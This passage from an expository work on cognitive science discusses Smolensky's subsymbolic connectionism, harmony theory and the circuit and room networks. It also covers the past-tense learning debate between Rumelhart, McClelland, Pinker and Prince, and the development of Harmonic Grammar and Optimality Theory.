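$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = F\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j\Big) - a_i$$

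where *F* is a fixed curve, such as the S-shaped one. Each activation moves towards the value that *F* gives for the unit's weighted input, and stops changing when it gets there. Another equation changes the weights as the network learns. Smolensky thought it too early to commit himself to particular equations.

The simplest way to interpret a connectionist network is to let each unit stand for a concept, much as a word does, and each weight for the strength of an association. Smolensky accepted that such a network may explain how quickly people name words, or how the surrounding letters affect the reading of a letter. But he thought it hopeless for answering questions or judging whether a sentence is grammatical, because it cannot represent the structures involved. With one unit per word, for example, "the dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" switch on the same units, and there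 are far too many possible sentences to give each its own unit.

The symbols in a program can have simple meanings because the program's operations are powerful. A single instruction can search a list or rearrange the parts of a sentence. A unit in a network can only add up its weighted inputs and apply a fixed function to the total. If the meanings in a network were simple too, the network could not account for the complexity of what people do. Smolensky concluded that the complexity must lie in the meanings, and that concepts must be patterns of activity across many units.

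If two concepts are each represented by a single unit, the direct influence of one on the other is a single number. If they are patterns over two groups of 100 units, 10,000 weights connect the groups, and the effect of one pattern on the other can depend on all of them. The same weights also connect every other pair of patterns over those groups. A school of connectionists at the University of Rochester instead kept units with word-like meanings and made each one more powerful, often like a small computer running a few lines of code.

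Smolensky's example of units with finer meanings is a model by Rumelhart and McClelland that turns the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. The model represents "go" as a large pattern over features that speakers do not think about when they say "went", such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". These features describe how the mouth forms neighbouring sounds.

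He conceded that there was no general method for finding the right features, though the choice matters a great deal because a network generalizes between items with similar patterns. Modellers could borrow features from existing theories, as Rumelhart and McClelland had borrowed theirs from linguistics. They could also study what hidden units learn, or work backwards from human behaviour, such as judgments of similarity, to the patterns that would produce it. He rated progress on all three methods as modest at best.

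The language researchers Alan Prince and Steven Pinker replied to Smolensky that symbolic theories had always used features below the level of concepts. Linguists' rules for the sounds of a language, for example, apply to features like voicing, which most speakers have never heard of. They thought it untenable for Smolensky to exclude formal linguistics from the symbolic paradigm, since its rules for processing these features are unmistakably symbolic. The philosopher William Lycan likewise argued that nothing in the symbolic view requires the mind's symbols to match the concepts in a person's own vocabulary.

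Fine-grained meanings do not distinguish networks from rule systems, because rules can also operate on fine-grained features. Smolensky's argument from meaning counts against programs whose symbols work like English words, which included much of the artificial intelligence of the time. To exclude rules that operate on finer features, he also needs the claim that mental operations are numerical, which he assumed.

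Prince and Pinker also argued that finer features are not enough. The past-tense model does not record the order of sounds separately, so each feature has to cover three neighbouring sounds at once. A feature is either on or off, so the model does not record how often it occurs and cannot distinguish *albal* from *albalbal*, two words of the Australian language Oykangand. It also represents *slit* and *silt* as no more alike than *bird* and *clam*.

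McCarthy criticized a limitation of a network that Smolensky and his colleagues had built to recognize kinds of rooms from features such as whether the room contains a stove. Each feature describes a single room, so the network cannot represent the fact that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. McCarthy suspected that adding this fact might require an entirely different network, but he thought it very likely that some subsymbolic system could describe where an object is and which way it points. Like the objection about the order of sounds, his objection is that the existing models lacked a way to represent relations, a problem Smolensky was trying to solve with tensor products.

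### Where an exact description is possible

The equations of a network refer only to units and weights. A theorist has to work out from these equations how one concept affects another, and Smolensky held that the answer will usually be approximate. The psychologist Jay Rueckl agreed, reasoning that a theory in terms of concepts might record how strongly a concept's pattern is present, but what the network does next can depend on which parts of the pattern are present.

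Suppose the pattern for a concept is (1, 1, 1, 1). The states (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1) each contain three quarters of it. A unit with incoming weights of 1, 0, 0 and −1 receives an input of 1 from the first state and −1 from the second. If the unit comes on only when its input is positive, the first state turns it on and the second does not. A law based only on the concept's strength cannot predict this difference, because the strength is the same in both states.

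Smolensky granted that people can usefully describe intuition in terms of concepts, but he expected such descriptions to be incomplete, informal or imprecise. His example is a network for reasoning about electric circuits whose behaviour only approximately follows rules. He claimed that a complete, formal and precise description is generally tractable only at the level of the units.

Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields thought that this turned a practical difficulty into a principle. If the equations are exact and a fixed list specifies which patterns stand for which concepts, someone with enough time can calculate the concepts' behaviour as precisely as they like. This is true, and Smolensky's word "tractable" does suggest a practical limit. But in the four-unit example the calculation is trivial, and there is still no law in terms of the concept alone. The prediction has to be calculated from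 the units, which is what Smolensky meant by saying that accurate explanations must descend to a lower level.

Other critics questioned the demand for exactness itself. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick complained that Smolensky had not explained what "complete" and "precise" mean, and saw no reason to expect a complete and precise description of intuition at any level. McCarthy suggested in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* that complete theories may not exist even for the units, just as the specification of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, is incomplete. Dan Lloyd, another philosopher, warned connectionists not to stake their future on the failure of theories about concepts, which might improve. The four-unit example proves only that some networks have no exact laws of concepts, and Smolensky gave no evidence that the networks behind human intuition are among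 them.

### Machines that simulate each other

Some critics of connectionism argued that it could not offer anything new, because an ordinary computer can simulate any of its networks. Nearly all the networks of the time existed only as such simulations. Networks can also simulate ordinary computers. It therefore seems possible that the mind is a rule interpreter at one level and a network at a lower one, so that both accounts of intuition are true. Smolensky considered each kind of simulation in turn.

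In the first case, a network merely implements a symbolic program that someone has translated into units and weights. The program is then an exact and complete account, in terms of concepts, of what the network does, which contradicts the claim that no such account is feasible. Smolensky wrote that if all valid connectionist models turned out like this, it would be a "genuine defeat" for the research he was describing.

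An ordinary computer can simulate a network of the kind Smolensky had in mind. The simulation contains symbols, but they stand for activations and weights. One variable might hold 0.37, the current activation of unit 212, but no variable stands for coffee or a kitchen. This contradicts the other half of the symbolic hypothesis, that the symbols behind intuition stand for the concepts people consciously use.

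The conflict is therefore between two descriptions of the same process, and it remains even though each kind of machine can simulate the other. But it depends on the demand for exactness, and Van Gulick pointed out that anyone who drops this demand can accept both descriptions, treating the network as the means by which the brain approximately runs a symbolic program.

Distributed storage alone would not create a conflict either. In his *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*, McCarthy imagines an ordinary computer with a holographic memory, which spreads every item over the whole storage medium but still returns it when given the usual address. No part of the medium corresponds to any single instruction, yet the computer runs the same programs. "Mere lack of localization doesn't amount to much", he concludes. Smolensky's argument also requires that the parts of a pattern affect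 what happens next in ways that a description in terms of whole concepts leaves out.

### Above the neurons

Smolensky thought it was a mistake to treat connectionist networks as models of nerve cells, as many people did. He compared the most general features of the cerebral cortex, as neuroscientists understood them in the 1980s, with those of a typical network.

| Feature | Cerebral cortex | Typical network | Match |
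|---|---|---|---|
| State | Continuous quantities, such as electrical potentials | Continuous activations and weights | Yes |
| Change over time | Continuous | Continuous | Yes |
| Place of knowledge | Adjustable interactions between neurons | Adjustable weights between units | Yes |
| Number of variables | Huge | Large | Yes |
| Interactions | Complex and highly varied | Complex and highly varied | Yes |
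| Position of cells | Dense links to neighbours, orderly maps to distant neurons | No positions, uniformly dense links | No |
| Position of connections | Strongly affects how signals combine | No positions | No |
| Links between distant areas | Intricate layout | Simple layout | No |
| Signals over long distances | Discrete | Continuous | No |
| Combining of inputs | Intricate, even within one neuron | A weighted sum | No |
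| Types of signal | Many | One | No |

It is also unclear what a unit would correspond to in the brain. Its activation might be the voltage of one neuron, that neuron's average firing rate, or the average rate of a whole population. Smolensky thought the data of the time were mostly of the wrong kind to settle such questions, because they described the brain's structure and contained little about how its activity changes. He compared a modeller who had only these data to someone trying to model the solar system with detailed records of the coloured bands on the planets, but without Newton's laws.

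Smolensky placed the subconceptual level between the neural and conceptual levels. A network operates more like the brain than a symbolic program does, but the meanings of its units are closer to the conceptual level, because modellers choose features by analysing the task rather than by recording from neurons. New learning methods such as back-propagation were widening the gap between networks and the brain, since they had a mathematical justification but no known neural counterparts. A mismatch with neurons is therefore not enough to refute a network model. For instance, researchers had damaged NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech. Their results could help show how complex networks in general respond to damage, even if NETtalk resembles no part of the brain.

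Some commentators thought the gap was smaller than the table suggests. Walter Freeman, who studied brain activity in animals, held that minor changes in definition would turn every mismatch into a match. Marten den Uyl argued that many mismatches come from comparing a single uniform network with a brain that probably contains a great many networks, connected in intricate ways. Lloyd pointed out that ignorance of the brain is temporary. Smolensky's classification still holds despite these points, because a network model leaves out much that is true of neurons.

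That omission causes trouble elsewhere in the argument, however. Dietrich and Fields asked why, if descriptions in terms of concepts only approximate the units, descriptions in terms of units do not merely approximate the neurons. Under Smolensky's own scheme, they do. Only a neural description of the brain is exact; the subconceptual description is a good approximation, and he allowed that even this might prove rough. The words "complete, formal and precise" thus apply to an artificial network, and to a brain only as far as the network matches it. For the brain, Smolensky can claim only that units approximate intuition more closely than concepts do.

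The journal's editor doubted that Smolensky had identified a level at all. The editor wrote that the word "level" has some clear uses, such as distinguishing software from hardware or a large-scale description from a small-scale one. But "symbolic" and "subsymbolic" did not seem to form such a pair, and "conceptual" and "subconceptual" seemed either to repeat the distinction between conscious and unconscious or to create a new level merely by stipulating it. Smolensky considered this a misunderstanding of his position. In the article, he uses "subsymbolic" for a paradigm, a way of modelling cognition, and "subconceptual" for the level at which that paradigm works.

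This answers the complaint about the first pair of words but not the second. The linguist George Lakoff suggested a helpful reading, in which Smolensky's levels are like the atomic and molecular levels in physics. On this reading, units are the parts and concepts are the patterns they form. The distinction between levels then does not depend on consciousness, although Smolensky used consciousness to say which patterns count as concepts.

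### How a network could follow rules

If a network produces intuition and a rule interpreter carries out conscious reasoning, it is hard to see how the two exchange information, or how practice turns one into the other. Smolensky therefore wanted a single network to do both. It would need a memory and the ability to understand language, which he considered a skill of the intuitive processor.

Suppose a learner driver memorizes the rule "if the light turns amber, prepare to stop". The network stores the rule as one pattern, part of which represents the condition and part the action. When the driver sees an amber light, the condition part becomes active, and the content-addressable memory fills in the rest. The network then interprets the action part as it would any other verbal instruction and carries it out. The new situation can activate another rule, which is carried out in the same way.

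The rules come one at a time only because the memory retrieves one item at a time and people can follow just one verbal instruction at once. Pianists learn to read several notes together, so Smolensky thought a pianist might be able to follow more than one musical rule at a time. Even the choice of rule is intuitive on this account, because the memory returns the rule that best fits the situation even when none fits exactly.

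Each time the driver follows the rule, the network gets another example of the right response to an amber light. Ordinary learning strengthens the direct connections from the sight to the response. After enough practice, these connections produce the response before the memory can recall the rule. Smolensky also used this to explain why people lose awareness of how they do things they have mastered. He suggested that people are conscious only of patterns that extend over large parts of the network and stay stable for a relatively long time. A recalled rule must stay active while the network interprets it, but a practised response does not need such a pattern.

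Knowledge of a task can therefore take two forms, both stored in weights. Reciting a rule a few times may be enough to store it, at least for a while, and the rule is the same in every context. Parallel skill takes much longer to acquire, because the weights for each constraint must work with those for thousands of others.

Smolensky saw an effect of this in children who first say "went", then "goed" or "wented", and later "went" again. In his account, the early weights reliably produce "went" while the child knows only a few verbs, most of them irregular. Once the child learns many regular verbs, the weights for "-ed" overwhelm the old ones, and the child needs long practice to build connections that cancel the ending for "go". Prince and Pinker replied that the balance between regular and irregular verbs does not shift in this way. They held that children first memorize past tenses and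 then acquire a rule for producing them.

The psychologist Walter Schneider doubted that one medium could hold both memorized rules and practised skills, because people often learn a rule in a single trial, while networks typically needed thousands of trials or more. The experiments on forgetting point to the same difficulty. A separate fast store, like the hippocampus in the two-system theory, would avoid this difficulty, but rules and skills would then no longer be stored in the same weights.

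In the published version of his commentary on Smolensky, McCarthy raised a case that seems to fit this account of rules. NETtalk has about 20,000 weights and learned pronunciation through long training. Yet an English speaker who hears that Q stands for "ch" and X for "sh" in the Chinese government's romanization system can use the fact at once when reading Chinese names aloud. No one does this by instantly adjusting thousands of connections. A network that could store the instruction as a sentence and recall it when needed could, in principle, do the same. McCarthy complained in later notes, however, that Smolensky's answer did not deal with words that have special pronunciations or that look English but need a foreign pronunciation in a particular context.

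The notes describe an example from Prince and Pinker as even more telling. In ice hockey, a player who hits someone with a raised stick has "high-sticked" them, not "high-stuck" them. The verb comes from a noun, and English speakers give such verbs a regular past tense even when they sound like irregular ones. No school teaches this, so speakers can't be recalling a memorized rule. A network that relied on similarity of sound would give the wrong answer. So people seem to follow a rule that belongs to neither of Smolensky's two forms of knowledge.

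Smolensky imagined a network of this kind proving a theorem. It would use intuition to propose goals and steps, and its rule interpreter to check that each step is valid. The network could then be both creative and reliable, and would not have to search through every possible step in turn.

Some current AI systems for mathematics divide the work in a similar way. A trained network writes a proof in a formal language, and a separate symbolic program, such as the proof checker Lean, accepts it only if every step follows. Smolensky thought this kind of hybrid might be useful in practice but was unsatisfactory as a theory of the mind, because it does not explain how people check their own reasoning.

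Smolensky admitted that nobody could yet build a network that understood instructions well enough to follow rules by recalling them from memory and interpreting them one by one. Today's language models do follow written instructions, so that obstacle is largely gone, but this does not establish that they follow them through the process he described.

### Doubts and predictions

Smolensky thought it "far from clear" that connectionist networks had enough computational power for high-level cognitive tasks, or that they were a sound basis for modelling human performance or the workings of the brain. He was equally unsure whether they could help explain competence, which is what an ideal speaker or reasoner knows, leaving aside slips and memory limits. Even if connectionism succeeded completely, he expected many existing research strategies to remain productive.

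Smolensky thought it very likely that connectionist networks would contribute at least as much as symbolic models to explaining how people perform higher-level tasks, and that they would stimulate better models of neural computation. He thought it likely that they would bring the most significant progress in several thousand years on the relation between mind and body. He also saw a reasonable chance that they would lead to a new kind of parallel analog computer that programs itself. He added that the theory of such computers might even challenge the belief that Turing machines can carry out every well-defined computation.

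David Touretzky, who built networks that manipulate symbols, replied that the central claim was "very badly in need of some supporting data", above all about language. He thought Smolensky had to find important facts about how people use language that symbolic theories cannot explain, or can explain only with contorted rules, and that the networks of 1988 were too limited to provide convincing evidence of such facts. Networks now hold conversations, write programs and prove theorems, so their computational power is no longer in doubt. It is harder to show that they model human performance, because a network can do a task well in ways that people do not.

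## How rule-like behaviour comes from soft constraints

An engineer's answers about a circuit usually agree with Ohm's law, and an English speaker who meets a new verb adds "-ed" to form its past tense. Rules describe both behaviours well, but Smolensky proposed that the intuitive processor contains only units and weights. He argued that it often behaves as if it had rules because a network satisfies many soft constraints at once, and under ideal conditions the best way to satisfy them can obey a rule exactly.

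### Harmony and temperature

A weight is a soft constraint on the two units it connects. A positive weight favours states in which both units are on, and a negative weight counts against them. No single weight settles anything, because the others can outvote it. Harmony measures how well a state satisfies all of them together. For units that are either on (1) or off (0),

$$H = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i\,a_j$$

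where *a_i* is the activation of unit *i*, *w_ij* is the weight between units *i* and *j*, and the sum takes each pair once.

Suppose three units stand for an oven, a sink and a bathtub in a room. The weight between oven and sink is 2, between sink and bathtub 1, and between oven and bathtub −3. The network has eight possible states.

| Oven | Sink | Bathtub | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 |
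| on | off | off | 0 |
| off | on | off | 0 |
| off | off | on | 0 |
| on | on | off | 2 |
| off | on | on | 1 |
| on | off | on | −3 |
| on | on | on | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 |

The network draws an inference by holding the known units fixed and finding the remaining state with the highest harmony. Given only a sink, the best state includes an oven and leaves out the bathtub. If a bathtub is also given, the best state has no oven, so the new information cancels the earlier conclusion. In ordinary logic, new premises never cancel a valid conclusion. Smolensky regarded this difference as basic to inference with soft constraints.

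A network that only ever raises its harmony can get stuck. If the sink and bathtub are on, switching any one unit lowers harmony from 1 to 0, although a kitchen would score 2. Hopfield's network has the same weakness. In his chapter on harmony theory in Rumelhart and McClelland's volumes, Smolensky avoided the problem by making the units' decisions partly random. A unit comes on with probability

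$$P(\text{on}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-I/T}}$$

Here *I* is the network's harmony with the unit on minus its harmony with the unit off. *T* is the computational temperature, and higher values make the decisions more random. In the bathroom state, *I* for the bathtub unit is 1. At a temperature of 1, the unit switches off 27% of the time, and the oven unit can then come on. At a temperature of 0.25, it switches off only 2% of the time.

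If the temperature stays fixed for long enough, the probability that the network is in a given state is proportional to *e* raised to the power *H*/*T*. At a temperature of 10, the kitchen has a probability of 15% and the bathroom 14%, close to the 12.5% that each of eight equally likely states would have. At 1, the probabilities are 49% and 18%, and at 0.25 they are 98% and 2%. The network therefore starts hot and cools gradually. Smolensky showed that if it cools slowly enough, the probability that it ends in a state of maximum harmony approaches 1.

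### A network for circuit problems

Smolensky and Mary Riley used this method to model how an expert answers a physics question without consciously applying any laws. In the question, a battery drives a current through two resistors in series. If the second resistance goes up while the first resistance and the battery's voltage stay the same, what happens to the current and to the voltage across each resistor?

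The network represents changes in seven quantities: the current, the two resistances, the voltage across each resistor, the total resistance and the total voltage. Each quantity has two feature units, one indicating whether it changes and the other whether the change is upward. Each of the 14 units takes the value 1 or −1.

A second layer contains 65 units that Smolensky called knowledge atoms. Each atom stands for one combination of changes that a law of physics allows, such as "the current goes down, the first resistance stays the same, and the voltage across it goes down", which Ohm's law permits. Five equations govern the circuit: Ohm's law for each resistor and for the whole circuit, the rule that the two voltages add up to the total voltage, and the same rule for the resistances.

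Each of the five equations allows 13 combinations of changes, which makes 65 in all. In the equation for total resistance, for example, the two separate resistances can each go up, go down or stay the same, which gives nine cases. In seven of them, the changes in the two resistances determine the change in the total. In the other two, one resistance rises and the other falls, so the total can go up, go down or stay the same. That gives 7 + 6 = 13 combinations.

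An atom is either active (1) or inactive (0), and the harmony of the network depends on how well the active atoms match the features:

$$H = \sum_{\alpha} a_\alpha\left(\frac{r \cdot k_\alpha}{n_\alpha} - \kappa\right)$$

In this formula *a_α* is the activation of atom α, *r* is the list of feature values, and *k_α* is the atom's own pattern, with a zero for every feature it ignores. The number of features the atom specifies is *n_α*, and κ is a threshold. (The general formula also gives each atom a strength, but in this model all the strengths are 1.)

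By the end of a run κ is 0.75. An atom that specifies six features then adds 0.25 to the harmony if all six match. If one is wrong, the atom would contribute (5 − 1)/6 − 0.75, or about −0.08, so harmony is higher with the atom inactive. A correct answer matches one atom for each of the five equations and has a harmony of 1.25, while an answer that breaks one of the equations can reach at most 1.

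Smolensky posed the problem by fixing the features of the three known quantities and giving the others random values. He then lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.25 while each unit updated its value about 500 times. In 28 of 30 runs, the network reached the right answer, which was that total resistance rises, current falls, and voltage falls across the first resistor and rises across the second. Smolensky estimated that neurons could make 500 updates in about five seconds, roughly the time a person might need to solve the problem.

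Each update is a small decision, and most of those made early in a run are soon reversed. Eventually a feature stops changing, which Smolensky called a macrodecision. When he averaged the 30 runs, the features settled in the order total resistance, current, first voltage, second voltage, with the first two very close together. A program that applied the laws one at a time would determine them in the same order, since it needs the total resistance to find the current and the current to find the first voltage.

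The network settles the total resistance before the current, although it contains no instruction to do so. The known features never change, so the atoms that agree with them are active more steadily than the others, and these atoms settle the total resistance. Once the total resistance is stable, it acts much like another known feature and helps to settle the current. The order therefore comes from how closely each quantity depends on the given ones.

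### Competence and performance

A version of the distinction between competence, or ideal knowledge, and actual performance applies to the circuit network. If a problem has one right answer and the network has unlimited time, it is certain to find that answer, so Ohm's law and the other equations describe its competence exactly. Its performance is a random search for high harmony, and no step of that search uses these equations.

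The difference shows when conditions are not ideal:

- **Contradictory information.** Suppose a problem states that both resistances go up and that their total goes down. No state can satisfy the law for total resistance, but some states satisfy the other four, with a harmony of 1. The network tends towards one of these. In classical logic, by contrast, any conclusion at all follows from a contradiction.
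- **Missing information.** If one resistance goes up and the other goes down by unknown amounts, the total may rise, fall or stay the same. Three complete answers obey all five laws, and the network settles on one of them. A system that can only draw valid conclusions would leave the total open.
- **Too little time.** Faster cooling makes it more likely that the network stops in a state that breaks a law.

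Smolensky contrasted this with the brittleness of symbolic programs. A programmer could write one that ranks answers by the number of laws they break, but it would need extra machinery, whereas the network handles well-posed and ill-posed problems by the same process. Picking one of several possible answers is not always desirable, though, since an engineer who doesn't know whether the total resistance has risen should say so.

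Riley and Smolensky built in the network's knowledge by deriving its atoms from the laws of physics. The atoms amount to a complete list of what the laws allow, so the best states unsurprisingly obey those laws. The simulation shows that a parallel search can find these states and does so in a sensible order, but it provides little evidence about whether a network could acquire such knowledge. The feature units also represent things any physics student would name, such as a fall in the current, so the model does not illustrate units with finer meanings than conscious concepts.

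Harmony theory's learning procedure strengthens an atom whenever its pattern occurs in the environment, and weakens it whenever the pattern occurs while the network runs without input. The strengths stop changing when both happen equally often. Smolensky suggested that a beginner's network would need several coolings to solve a circuit problem, each producing one conscious step, while an expert's would need only one. A rule such as "if both resistances go up and the battery stays the same, the current goes down" would then describe what a network can complete in one cooling. In a rival theory, practice combines small rules into larger ones that the mind stores ready for use. Smolensky had not tested his account with simulations.

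### Rooms without room units

Psychologists use the word "schema" for a package of knowledge about a typical thing or situation. Artificial intelligence programs stored schemas as data structures with slots and default values. Smolensky thought people's schemas were more flexible. Someone who gets a headache in a fancy restaurant may ask the waitress for an aspirin, although a standard restaurant script would not include this step and a headache script would lead to the medicine cabinet at home. Smolensky proposed that small pieces of knowledge combine into a suitable schema when it is needed.

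The room network Smolensky built with Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton is an example. They asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as whether the room has a window or contains a toilet. The network has one unit for each feature, and they calculated its weights from the statistics of the descriptions. When they turned on the units for ceiling and oven, the units for coffee cup and coffee pot also came on, while those for fireplace and computer stayed off.

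Forty features, each present or absent, give about a trillion possible rooms. Harmony peaks at a few of these states, and each peak is a typical room of one kind, such as a bathroom or an office. A bathroom without a bathtub has distinctly lower harmony than one with a bathtub. Near the bathroom peak, the network fills in a bathtub unless something else rules it out, just as a stored schema would fill in a default value. No unit stands for "bathroom", just as no unit in the three-unit network above stands for "kitchen".

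The weights came from people's descriptions, so the modellers did not decide in advance what a bathroom contains. Smolensky accepted that the schemas in such a network are informal and approximate, and that one might even call them "merely metaphorical descriptions".

### Learning the English past tense

The past tense of English verbs is a harder test, because the rule has many exceptions and researchers have recorded how children learn it. At the stage when children say "goed" instead of "went", they also add "-ed" to verbs they have never heard. Linguists had taken this as evidence that children have discovered a rule and apply it too widely.

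In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce the full sequence from "went" to "goed" and back in a network with no stored rule. The network has 460 input units for the sounds of the basic verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with every input unit connected directly to every output unit. It learns by a version of the delta rule that changes weights in steps of one. They used 506 verbs, divided into three groups.

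| Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 2 | 8 | Trained alone for 10 rounds, then with the next group |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | Added for another 190 rounds |
| 86 of low frequency | 72 | 14 | Testing only |

After ten rounds, the network did well on the frequent verbs, both regular and irregular. When the 410 new verbs were introduced, its performance on the frequent irregular verbs dropped. From about round 11 to round 30, forms with an added "-ed" were stronger than the correct ones. Then the correct forms recovered, and by round 200 the network got nearly all the features of all 420 verbs right.

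A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows why. Each input turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and one of units 7 and 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap the last, so (2, 5, 8) becomes (2, 5, 7). One of the 18 possible inputs, (1, 4, 7), is an exception that stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pair until it got each output unit right about 90% of the time. After ten rounds of training on all 18 pairs, it treated the exception as regular. It still got the exception wrong more than half the time after 40 rounds, but was nearly always right after 500.

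At first, nothing in the weights marks the exception as special. When the other pairs are added, 17 of every 18 examples push the weights towards the rule, and the exception shares those weights. Once the network makes few errors on the regular pairs, the exception causes most of the remaining corrections, and the weights slowly adjust to fit both. The toy network follows the course Smolensky described for "went" and "goed".

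The network also reproduced finer details of children's speech. Children tend to say "goed" before "wented". In the network, forms like "wented" started weak and gradually became about as strong as forms like "goed". Like children, the network often left verbs that already end in *t* or *d* unchanged. It had the most trouble with verbs like "blow", whose past tense changes the vowel without adding *t* or *d*, and children regularize these verbs the most.

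The network got more than 90% of the sound features right on the 86 new verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland then had it produce whole words and counted every form above a set strength. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, it produced only the correct form, and for another 12 it produced the correct form and at least one wrong one. It produced only wrong forms for six verbs, and no form strong enough to count for the other six, which included "jump" and "pump". Among the 14 irregular verbs, it produced "bid", "wept" and "clung", but also "weeped" and "clinged". Its worst answers were "squawked" for "squat" and "membled" for "mail".

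### The dispute over the past tense

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, praised the model for making precise predictions but rejected almost everything Rumelhart and McClelland had concluded from it. They objected, among other things, that the model fails at its own task. By the figures above, it gave the correct form and no other for only two thirds of the new regular verbs. No one expects a speaker who knows the rule to say "membled", since the rule keeps the whole verb and adds an ending.

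They also argued that the model can learn patterns found in no human language, such as forming a tense by reversing the sounds of a verb. It could learn this as easily as it learns to leave the sounds unchanged. It can't learn many rules that languages do have, and it doesn't explain why regular and irregular verbs behave so differently. Irregular verbs come in small families that sound alike, such as "sing" and "ring", while the regular ending attaches to verbs regardless of how they sound.

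In disputing the model's account of children's errors, Pinker and Prince mainly criticised its training schedule. The share of regular verbs jumps from 20% to 80% between rounds 10 and 11, and the dip in performance depends on this jump. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that the change was too abrupt, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. This is only a partial defence, because Pinker and Prince denied that the proportion of regular verbs rises when the errors begin. They also explained forms like "ated" differently, proposing that the child mistakes "ate" for the basic form of the verb and applies the rule to it. For two further patterns, including children's treatment of verbs ending in *t* or *d*, they found that the model and rule-based theories make the same predictions.

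Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated some of the criticism of the test results. They noted that young children in a study by Jean Berko gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time, so children don't follow the rule perfectly either. They also expected connections among the output units to correct the strangest answers. But adults know the rule much better than Berko's children, and the model was already nearly perfect on the verbs it was trained on.

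The argument later turned to what each theory predicts about people. Pinker and his colleagues had proposed that a rule handles regular verbs and a memory for words handles irregular ones. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson took this to predict that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that the ending applies equally to verbs of any sound or meaning, and that brain damage can impair the rule while sparing the memory. A single network predicts gradual learning, an influence of sound and meaning on every verb, and no separate rule to damage. McClelland and Patterson concluded that the evidence favoured the network on all three points, but Pinker's side interpreted much of the same evidence as support for the rule-and-memory theory.

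Later networks removed some of the original model's faults. Networks with hidden units, trained by back-propagation, could regularize some irregular verbs without a sudden change in their training. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a network that reads a verb one sound at a time and writes its past tense the same way, which avoids the awkward code for triples of sounds. It learned almost all its training verbs, including the irregular ones, and gave the right form for nearly all new regular verbs, so the objection that a network cannot master the task no longer holds. But in 2019 Maria Corkery and her colleagues found that networks of this kind matched people's judgments of invented verbs only modestly, and that the match varied between copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights.

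Whether such a network has learned a rule depends partly on what counts as one. Marcus (2003) defines a rule of this sort as a relation between variables, like an equation in algebra. "Add *-ing* to the stem", for example, applies to any stem. A network can produce the right output for every verb anyone tests and still lack this generality, if its success depends on new verbs resembling old ones. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, but thought that the model's ideas had spread widely and had moved the study of language towards the statistical patterns that learners hear.

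### From harmony to grammar

Smolensky took the idea of harmony in a different direction, away from learning verbs and towards the form of grammars. Suppose that a network represents a sentence or word as the sum of the patterns for its parts, *a* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + ... . The harmony formula can then be written in terms of the parts:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^{T}W a = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} c_i^{T}\,W\,c_j$$

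Every term depends on only two parts of the structure, or on one part paired with itself. A term is therefore a soft rule about symbols, such as "a structure that contains both of these parts loses 3 points of harmony", even though the network has only units and weights. In 1990 Géraldine Legendre, Yoshiro Miyata and Smolensky used this result to build a theory of language called Harmonic Grammar. It assigns a number to each constraint, and the grammatical form is the one with the highest total harmony.

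Japanese words borrowed from English give a small example. Sounds like *b*, *d* and *g* are voiced, which means that the vocal cords vibrate, while *p*, *t* and *k* are not. Three constraints matter here. A voiced double consonant costs 2 points, two voiced consonants of this kind in the same word also cost 2, and changing a sound from voiced to unvoiced costs 3. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

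| English word | Voiced form | Harmony | Changed form | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | reddo | −2 | retto | −3 |
| buggy | bagii | −2 | bakii | −3 |
| bed | beddo | −2 − 2 = −4 | betto | −3 |

"Reddo" and "bagii" each break only one of the weaker constraints, so they keep their voiced sounds. "Beddo" breaks both, and their combined weight exceeds that of the constraint against changing the sound, so it becomes "betto". Japanese speakers do often say "betto" for "bed", but they keep the *dd* in "reddo".

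Smolensky's next collaborator was Alan Prince, who had attacked the past tense model with Pinker. In 1993 the two proposed Optimality Theory, which replaces Harmonic Grammar's numerical weights with a strict ranking of constraints. A form that breaks a higher constraint loses to one that doesn't, however many lower constraints the second form breaks. All languages share the same constraints but rank them differently. Strict ranking is a special case of soft constraints, because Harmonic Grammar gives the same results if its weights are far enough apart. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, for example, it takes more than ten breaches of the weakest constraint to outweigh one breach of the next.

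Strict ranking does not let two weaker constraints together override a stronger one, which makes the Japanese words harder to explain. Since "reddo" and "bagii" keep their voiced sounds, the constraint against changing a sound must rank above both of the others. The theory then predicts "beddo". To get "betto", it needs an extra constraint against breaking both of the weaker ones in the same word. But strict ranking also limits which grammars are possible, and many linguists saw this as an advantage because the world's languages seem to vary within limits.

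Optimality Theory became one of the main approaches to the sound patterns of language. Linguists can use it without any network, by listing the possible forms and comparing which constraints each one breaks. Its success therefore supports the idea that a grammar resolves conflicts between constraints that can be broken, but it is only weak evidence that the constraints come from weights between units.

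Gradient Symbolic Computation, which Smolensky, Matthew Goldrick and Donald Mathis presented in 2014, returns to a network model. In this theory a position in a word can hold a blend of symbols, such as 0.7 of a *k* and 0.3 of a *g*. Harmony has two components. One comes from the grammar, and the other is highest when each position holds exactly one fully active symbol. The second component starts weak and grows during processing, so the network can pass through blends before it settles on single symbols, much as the circuit network's features flicker before they settle. If this component grows too fast, the network may settle on the wrong form.

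Slips of the tongue are one reason to think that mental states can blend symbols. When speakers say a *k* where they meant a *g*, recordings show that the *k* often keeps slight acoustic traces of the *g*. We would expect these traces if a network had not fully suppressed the intended symbol, but not if the speaker had simply selected the wrong one.

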